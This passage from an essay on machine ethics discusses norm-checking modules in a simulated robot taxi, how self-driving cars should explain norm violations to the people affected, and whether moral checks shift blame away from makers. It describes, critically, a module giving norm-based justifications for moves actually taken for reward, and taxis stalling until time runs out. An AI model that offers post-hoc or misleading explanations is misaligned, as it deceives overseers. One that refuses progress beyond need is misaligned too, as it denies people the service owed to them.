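A more serious weakness is that the module compares the number of violations before their importance. If one move broke a single safety norm and another broke two minor duties, the module would choose the first, and the ranking of Safety above Duty would not affect the choice. The robot could truthfully explain that it chose the move with fewer violations, but few people would accept that as a justification.

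The module can also justify moves that the taxi made for other reasons. In one mode, the module removes forbidden moves, so its account correctly explains why the taxi didn't go east. In another, used for training, the taxi chooses freely and only receives a penalty for a bad choice. A user can ask about any move in any situation, and the module will answer in terms of norms even if the taxi went west because it expected a larger reward there. The record should therefore show which mode was running. If the norms permit several moves, they cannot explain why the taxi chose one over the others.

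Over 100 simulated trips, the module eliminated moves away from safety in emergencies, which had averaged 6.97 per trip without it. But the share of passengers delivered fell from 98 to 55 per cent, sometimes because the taxi waited at a safe place until time ran out. Some of this drop is justified, since a taxi should wait out a hurricane even if that makes it late. Neufeld and van Berkel did not test the explanations on people, who would want something much shorter than the module's full list of derivations.

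They also leave for later the case where an agent breaks a norm now to avoid breaking more norms soon, which is common on the road. A car that moves over early for an ambulance does this, and its explanation would have to include what it expected to happen if it stayed where it was.

### When the other person has driven away

Suppose the car moves over for the ambulance and leaves only nine metres between itself and the driver behind. She brakes hard and takes the next exit. The passengers can ask the car why it cut her off, but she can't.

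The driver behind the car never hears its justification, so it cannot affect her trust. The car could show a message on its rear window, but reading it would distract her when she most needs to watch the road. An indicator shows what the car is doing but not why, and she will probably learn more from the siren than from the car. If explanations do work better during a violation than after it, that is a reason to signal early, even though the signal omits most of the explanation.

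She still has the strongest claim to an explanation, because she bore the risk. She should be able to report the time and place to the company and get an answer based on the car's records. The passengers deserve an explanation too, but their approval doesn't settle whether the car treated her fairly, since they gained from the manoeuvre or at least lost nothing.

Most people in her position will never complain, so a regulator has to ask on their behalf. A regulator can also notice patterns that no single driver could. One sudden lane change for an ambulance may be justified, but if a company's cars produce the same justification hundreds of times a month in a city with few ambulances, the detector or the ranking is faulty.

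When a robot breaks a norm, the company should account for it. Malle and Scheutz describe blame as a way of teaching that gives violators reasons not to repeat what they did. Blame can regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot can learn from it. A car whose software stays the same until the next update can't, but the company can change the behaviour of every car it runs.

For the ambulance explanation to be true, the log must show at least two things. It must show that the car detected the ambulance before it started to move over. If the car detected it half a second later, the company came up with this reason afterwards. The log must also show why the car didn't wait until the driver had passed. For example, the car might have expected that waiting would delay the ambulance by four seconds. The driver may think a four-second delay would have been fine, but then she and the company at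 least disagree about something specific.

Many of the planners that weigh risk or courtesy could not give this account as built. They add up penalties and choose the action with the lowest total, and nobody can tell from totals of 3 and 4.25 which norm was overridden. The company would have to log each penalty separately and decide beforehand which norm it represents. It should also admit when there is no justification. In its recall filing on school buses, Waymo explained why the cars had moved off but did not claim that they were right to.

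A self-driving car usually can't explain itself to the person it wrongs, while a kitchen robot can at least talk to the cook. The car should therefore break a norm at someone's expense less readily than the kitchen robot. A reasonable test is whether that person would probably accept the car's reason if she knew it.

### Do moral checks let makers off?

Some critics think that robots should not have moral checks at all. One version of their objection runs as follows:

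1. A robot that checks its actions against moral norms looks like a moral agent.
2. People blame whatever looks like a moral agent.
3. The more they blame the robot, the less they blame its makers.
4. Makers who escape blame will take less care.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) come close to the first premise in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They argue that the word "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. But they don't argue that makers would escape blame, and only mention in passing that other philosophers, Johnson and Miller, want responsibility to stay "tethered to humans".

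The first two premises are plausible, and supporters of moral competence in robots partly agree with them. Malle and Scheutz expect that if a robot seems to have norms and one other element of moral competence, such as moral decision making, people will treat it as a moral agent that has obligations and can be blamed. A robot that visibly checks the propriety of its actions seems to have both. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) similarly links how people judge machines to how much agency they perceive in them. *Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming robots is irrational and morally wrong, but even if it is, a maker could still benefit when people blame the robot.

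How a robot talks about its actions should affect how people assign blame. The driver behind a self-driving car can't see a check that runs inside its motion planner, but a robot that says "I decided that your safety mattered more" makes its judgement visible. A message such as "The company has set this car to give way to ambulances" offers the same kind of justification and also tells people whom to complain to.

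The third premise is the weakest, because people can blame one party more without blaming another less. In the study where people judged automated crashes more harshly, they blamed both the automation and the designers more. Legal responsibility also doesn't have to follow public feeling. California's new notices for traffic violations go to the company, regardless of whether bystanders blame the car. Whether makers will take less care, as the fourth premise claims, depends largely on such rules.

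The best reply is that a propriety check can be part of a maker's duty to design a product well. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody calls these moral agents. They also compare robots to a therapy dog in a care home, whose trainers make it safe without expecting it to reason about ethics. A check on how a robot carries knives can work in the same way. Malle and Scheutz also distinguish moral competence from moral agency. Responding to the critique, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) distinguish machines built to avoid unethical consequences from machines meant to behave ethically themselves. Designers who give a robot a list of forbidden actions need only aim for the first kind, which is more modest.

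Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call such machines "safe robots". That name is too narrow by their own argument, because they insist that ethics is about more than safety.

When a machine doesn't check its own actions against moral norms, somebody has still made the moral decision in advance. In one example, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser won't let it start. The case has been used to show how hard it is to program a machine to prevent misuse. The breathalyser does no moral reasoning, yet it strands her because somebody decided that it should make no exceptions. That person or company should answer for the decision, and would be equally responsible if the device had a list of exceptions.

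The reply is harder to defend for a robot that can override its own prohibitions. If Rob's moral reasoner leads him to give the medicine in a situation nobody foresaw, his maker may say that no one could have known. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a good answer to this, though they were addressing a different argument. Nobody could predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this was harmless because it only played Go. Makers choose where their robots work, so a company that sends an unpredictable robot into a sick person's bedroom has chosen to take that risk and should answer for what happens there.

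A written ranking may even make it harder for makers to avoid responsibility. "Safety ranks above Duty" is a line in a program, and an investigator can ask who wrote it, who approved it and why. A taxi that had learned only from rewards would have no such line. But the company usually holds the records and could publish only the justifications that make it look good, so investigators need access to the logs.
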